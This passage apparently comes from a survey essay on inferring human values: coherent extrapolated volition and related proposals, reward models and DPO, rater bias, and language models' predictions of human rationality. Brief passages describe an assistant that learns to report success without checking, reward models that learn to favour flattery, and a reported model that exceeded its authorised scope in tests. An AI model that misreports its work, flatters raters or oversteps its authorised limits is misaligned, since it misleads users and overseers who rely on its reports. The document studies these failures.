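Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) is the oldest of these proposals. The AI predicts what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it acts where the predicted wishes agree. The part about knowledge is the least controversial. Someone who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. Being more like the person one wishes to be changes the wishes themselves. Alice, who wants cake but wishes she didn't, would presumably stop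 wanting it.

The idealised people judge the result, though Yudkowsky added some safeguards. The AI should be less willing to act if its predictions vary widely, if people's wishes contradict each other, or if the result would be hard to explain to people as they are now. He also considered letting one person look at the outcome and cancel it, but not change it. He gave no formula for any of this.

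Christiano's *indirect normativity* (2012) replaces the ideal person with a precise thought experiment. The designers record a lot of data about someone's brain, and the AI finds the simplest programs that fit the data. These programs define how the person would respond to any input. The thought experiment then places her in a simulated environment with practically unlimited time and computing power, where she can do research, consult copies of herself, and eventually write down a utility function. The AI maximises whatever she would write. It doesn't have to run the simulation, since it can reason about the result the way a mathematician can about a number too large to calculate. It could guess early on, for example, that she wouldn't write down a function that favours killing everyone.

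Tamsin Leake took inspiration from PreDCA but doubted that its mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind. Leake's *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (2022) use a real event instead. Suppose Alice receives a computer file and has 24 hours to save a reply. The file contains data so distinctive that the AI can locate it in any accurate model of the world. The AI then tries to infer what Alice would have replied if the file had contained something else, such as a question about which utility function an AI should maximise.

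A day is too short to answer that, so her reply can include notes and a request for another day. The AI then works out what she would have written if the original file had contained those notes. With 3,650 such days, she would have ten years to think, although the real Alice lived through only one of them. She starts every day in the same state of mind and only the notes change, so if she was craving cake that morning, she would crave it on all 3,650 days. Leake has since written out much of this definition as mathematics, including how the AI locates the file and replaces its contents.

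### A chain of steps that each seem right

Armstrong's 2013 post "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" describes how his own values might change under extrapolation. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic. Once he is, he comes to care about animals, then sees no reason to favour humans over them. Later versions of him find the boundary of sentience arbitrary and value all living things, then find the boundary of life arbitrary too and value everything, including rocks. The seventh version notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He concludes that he should destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

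Each version of Armstrong chooses to become the next one, but the first would be horrified by the last. Armstrong argues that although you may trust the person you want to be to do the right thing, you can't trust him to want to be the right person. He doesn't claim that this drift is inevitable, but because it is possible, he wants his initial values to win whenever they conflict badly with the extrapolated ones.

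One reply is that a good extrapolation would take Armstrong's horror into account, since Yudkowsky's definition requires the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish, and Armstrong doesn't wish to be extrapolated that way. But this gives his present self a veto, and the proposal was supposed to let people correct their present mistakes. Many people in the past would have been horrified by moral views that are now common. Ku's remark about virtuous people applies here, since anyone who gives priority to their initial values also keeps the flaws in those values.

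Requiring agreement is more promising, because if different people drift in different directions, the AI won't act on any one person's strange conclusion. But this offers no protection if the same seductive argument persuades everyone. Leake's intervals limit drift by having the same Alice read the notes every day. She could stop if they began to alarm her, though a long enough series of notes might still lead her to a strange conclusion through pages that each seem reasonable. PreDCA avoids the chain because it infers what the user wants now and doesn't extrapolate, but this also makes lock-in a greater worry.

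### What each proposal makes people decide

| Proposal | What the AI works from | What people fix in advance | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreDCA and its successors | The user's policy before the AI started | The scoring formula, the measure of simplicity, the test for who is the user | The user's present utility function |
| MetaEthical AI | A complete causal model of human brains | What counts as a belief, value or norm; how much weight charity gets | The person's own norms for deciding what to value |
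| Coherent extrapolated volition | All of humanity | Which improvements count as idealising, whose wishes count, how much agreement is enough | Idealised people |
| Indirect normativity | Recordings of one person's brain | The person, her simulated environment, the form of her answer | The simulated person |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | One file and one reply in the real world | The person, the length of the interval, the first question | The person, over many imagined intervals |

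The last two proposals need the fewest assumptions about what a preference is, because they leave that question to a person. But the result then depends almost entirely on who she is. If she reasons badly or has cruel values, nothing in the definition corrects for that. PreDCA and MetaEthical AI don't ask the person to work out her own utility function, so they need a theory that separates what she wants from her mistakes.

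Even with a complete definition, developers would still have to get an AI to pursue it. They train current systems by scoring what the systems do, and nobody can score an answer that depends on what Alice would write after ten years of imagined mornings.

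## Inferring preferences with language models

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on what people seem to prefer. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person picks, and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to give the picked answers higher scores. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Other researchers ask a language model what somebody wants. Both methods contain a human model, although in the second nobody has to write it down.

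### The choice rule inside a reward model

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat this training as a form of IRL. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The programmer knows every part of this decision process except the reward, which has to come from data about people. If the discount factor is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300, and if it is lower, the shorter answer is better.

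Knowing the transitions removes one of the errors that Skalse and Abate warned about, but only for the text itself. If an answer advises Alice about cake, its value to her depends on what happens after she reads it, and nobody knows the transition probabilities for that.

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

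$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A)+\exp R(B)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta=1$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters pick $A$ over $B$ 80% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 1.39, the same as for Alice's cake.

The comparisons determine only the differences in score between answers to the same question. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question about cake wouldn't change any prediction, so we can't tell from the data whether any of the answers was good.

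Some developers do without a separate reward model. In *direct preference optimisation*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, they train the language model on the comparisons directly. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from that model. If $\pi$ is the best possible model under reward function $R$ and this penalty, then

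$$R(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers can therefore replace the rewards in that formula with the model's own probabilities. This saves a step, but they still assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational.

### Raters who are biased or miss things

The formula allows only for random mistakes, so a reward model treats any consistent bias as a preference. Suppose a truthful answer about cake and sleep is worth 1 point more to a rater than one that praises her taste, but praise makes an answer seem 2 points better than it is. She picks the flattering answer 73% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher.

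Pooling the raters' choices also assumes that they share one reward function. Suppose nine out of ten raters slightly prefer answer $A$ and pick it 60% of the time, while the tenth strongly prefers $B$ and picks $A$ only 1% of the time. Together they pick $A$ 54% of the time, so the reward model scores $A$ 0.16 higher than $B$. But if each rater is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, the average of their individual reward differences favours $B$ by 0.09.

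A rater without any bias can still mislead the reward model if she sees only part of what happened. Suppose Alice asks two assistants to find a cake that won't spoil her sleep. One reports that it found nothing, and the other reports success. A suitable cake is worth 2 to her, an unsuitable one −2, and no cake 0. In her experience, reports of success are right 90% of the time, so the second report seems worth 1.6, and she prefers it with a probability of 83%. The reward model learns to give 1.6 to reports of success. Alice's 90% estimate was correct when she gave her ratings, but it becomes false if training then produces an assistant that always reports success without checking. If only 30% of that assistant's cakes are suitable, its reports are worth −0.8 on average.

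People also overlook things that are in plain view. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that she passes a laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. Merker and colleagues model this with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature $\phi_i$:

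$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about the feature and $\beta_i$ is how closely she attends to it. Her movements depend only on their product, which is zero if either is zero. This is a simple example of the general problem of separating wants from mistakes.

Their robot looks for features that people may have neglected by finding those that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people keep the things they are controlling fairly constant. A language model estimates which of these features people are likely to care about, and the robot asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks the person to compare pairs of movements. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards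 what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the features the language model rates as irrelevant have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose comparison would be most informative, and can tell the person which feature to look at.

In simulations with a robot arm, this starting point led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a set-up where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task on two tasks under every condition. The better starting point and the explanations each improved the inferred rewards, and combining them helped most.

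In that user study, the researchers told the robot which features were neglected and which were irrelevant, so the study didn't test the language model's judgement. In simulations where only one feature was in doubt, the gains from the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who compares two movements only by their distance from a laptop doesn't reveal how she would trade that distance off against spilling the coffee.

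### Asking a language model what someone wants

In Merker and colleagues' work, the language model only helps decide which features matter. In *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), a project from Apple and the University of Colorado, the language model infers the preferences themselves and writes them down in words. Given an example of something a user did, the system attempts the same task using its current list of the user's preferences. If its result differs from the user's, the language model revises the list to explain the difference, up to three times. It splits each preference into simple parts and scores each part against the user's other examples, from −2 for "strongly contradicts" to +2 for "strongly confirms". The system drops parts whose average score is too low.

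Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PREDICT on two kinds of task. In one, simulated users moved around a small grid collecting objects whose shapes and colours they liked. The other was summarising articles and writing emails in a user's preferred style. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0 meant acting with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 meant acting with full knowledge of them. PREDICT beat its baselines by 66.2 points on the grid and 41.0 points on the writing tasks.

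Both figures depend on the choice of baseline. On the grid, the baseline was a program that copied behaviour and had at most a few examples from each user. It scored about 3, while PREDICT scored about 69. Without its three refinements, PREDICT still scored about 61, so most of the gain came from using a language model rather than the refinements. On the writing tasks, the baseline was an earlier preference-inferring method called CIPHER. Simply showing the language model the user's previous texts did as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries. Combining this with PREDICT worked best, scoring about 91.

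The inferred preferences were also less accurate than the behaviour they produced. On the grid, the inferred list and the true one overlapped by only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. That is enough for collecting objects but too low for finding out what someone likes.

All the users were simulated, and the same language model, GPT-4o, inferred the writing preferences and played the users who had them. None of these users had a weakness they wanted to overcome. The checking step assumes that a real preference shows up consistently in what someone does, which is sensible for writing style. But Alice buys cake every evening, so the check would accept a preference for cake and reject a preference for going without it.

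Other systems combine a language model with the older methods. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model suggests what a person might want and estimates how likely each action would be under each suggestion. The system then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the suggestions against what the person did. Evans and colleagues had to list the possible explanations by hand, so automating this step is useful. However, the language model also estimates how people act, so the result depends on how well it predicts human behaviour.

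Inferring even simple household preferences is still difficult. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that only 52% of preferences about sequences of actions were inferred correctly from demonstrations. After seeing someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often skipped the washing. It did better when it first had to describe the person's habit.

### Whether language models expect too much of people

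In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent human behaviour. They tested models available in 2024, when the paper was first posted, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In one experiment, the models predicted which of two gambles people had chosen in each of 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the people had done.

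Choosing the lower average payoff can be rational, since someone who takes a certain \$5 over an even chance of \$12 may dislike risk. But the predictions were wrong about people whether or not their choices were rational, and a learner that makes such predictions will misinterpret their behavior.

In the second experiment, the models instead inferred preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

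So GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, even though it predicted them badly. Liu and colleagues explain this by earlier findings that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. An assistant for Alice needs to predict that she will give in at the bakery door, and to judge, as her friends would, that this is a lapse. Interpreting choices as people do helps the assistant make that judgement, but it may also share people's mistaken expectations about behaviour.

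Later studies have mostly had similar results. Economists at HSE University in Moscow and the University of Lausanne had models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the average is 30, the winning number is 20, but a player who expects everyone to reason perfectly will pick 0. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they played "too smart". The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models standing in for people in business experiments were biased in the same direction as people, but their decisions were on average closer to the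 best one than people's were.

More capable models may behave less like people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes that beyond some size, models reason towards the theoretically correct strategy and away from how people play. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that such models' risky choices are easier to describe with a simple formula than those of ordinary chat models.

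Bini and colleagues (2026) report a more mixed pattern. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. But the full paper, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), lists its advanced models as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which are no newer than the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

Much of this later evidence concerns the models' own choices. A model could choose rationally and still predict that people won't, just as an economist can. The number game is better evidence about what a model expects of other players, because a player can win only by predicting their choices. Neither kind of study shows whether newer models still interpret people's choices the way people do.

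### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and that programmers could get its judgements just by asking. He thought this weakened an older worry that nobody could specify human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them safely.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act accordingly. A con artist, for example, can understand his victim's wishes perfectly and still act against them. In a possible AI example, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope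 in internal tests. Such a failure supports the reply only if the model understood its limits and exceeded them anyway.

The reply only partly answers Barnett, who claimed more than that the AI understands human values. If developers can question a model about values and get good answers, they can use them to train or supervise another system. This would be real progress on the problem IRL was meant to solve, since Ng and Russell's method couldn't distinguish a love of cake from complete indifference.

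The model's answers need to be much more accurate when an AI uses them as a target than when a person uses them as advice, though. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about a few plans will probably never notice. But an AI that searches a million harmful plans for ones the model approves will find about a thousand. Barnett's argument therefore works best for ordinary situations, where the model has seen many human judgements and nobody is searching for its errors. A powerful AI could be outside those situations most of the time.

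### Where the assumptions have gone

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the text that language models learn from is also human behaviour. An explanation in which everyone always wants exactly what they do predicts that text as well as any other explanation. Even if a model could perfectly predict how people would answer "What does Alice want?", somebody would still have to decide that the answer counts as the truth about Alice.

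This decision is a normative assumption that Alice wants what sensible people would say she wants if they knew her situation. It is a good assumption because it can be stated in one sentence and excludes all the degenerate explanations, since hardly anyone would say that Alice never makes mistakes or always does what she hates. It also draws on many smaller assumptions about anger, temptation and embarrassment, which Gorman and Armstrong thought would be hopelessly complicated to write out by hand. Schwarzer and colleagues needed examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards. Novels, advice columns and gossip provide similar examples, except that the labels are other people's opinions.

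The drawback is that nobody can read the smaller assumptions in a language model. Readers of Evans and colleagues' program can see that it treats steep discounting as a mistake, and can object. The model's corresponding assumption depends on billions of sentences and on who wrote them. In Miller's study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently, so a model trained mostly on American text may apply American assumptions to an Indian user, even though nobody chose this.

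Such assumptions may be hard to correct afterwards. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what language models would say to someone who has baked a bad cake. They fitted a Boltzmann model of polite speech to the answers to estimate separate weights for being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both. They then trained two language models with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. The choice of starting model affected the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. However, both starting models had already been trained to some extent to follow instructions, so the difference between them may partly reflect earlier feedback.

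We can also inspect a model's assumptions from outside by asking it about many cases that differ in one detail, but the wording can affect the answers. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products in 140,000 trials. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practicality, for example by calling the purchase a treat. If their judgements about other people shift in the same way, a model's view of Alice may depend on whether the questioner calls the cake a treat or a habit.

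Such cues also shift people's choices. According to the economic theory that Sun and colleagues used, the cues do this by making people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The theory may be wrong about people, but the result suggests that a model can match human judgements in familiar cases for different reasons, and so could differ from them in unfamiliar cases.

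The two methods also affect each other, because the language model used to infer what Alice wants has usually been trained with a reward model. If raters prefer to hear that their habits are sensible, that training will bias the model towards the answer that Alice really wants the cake.
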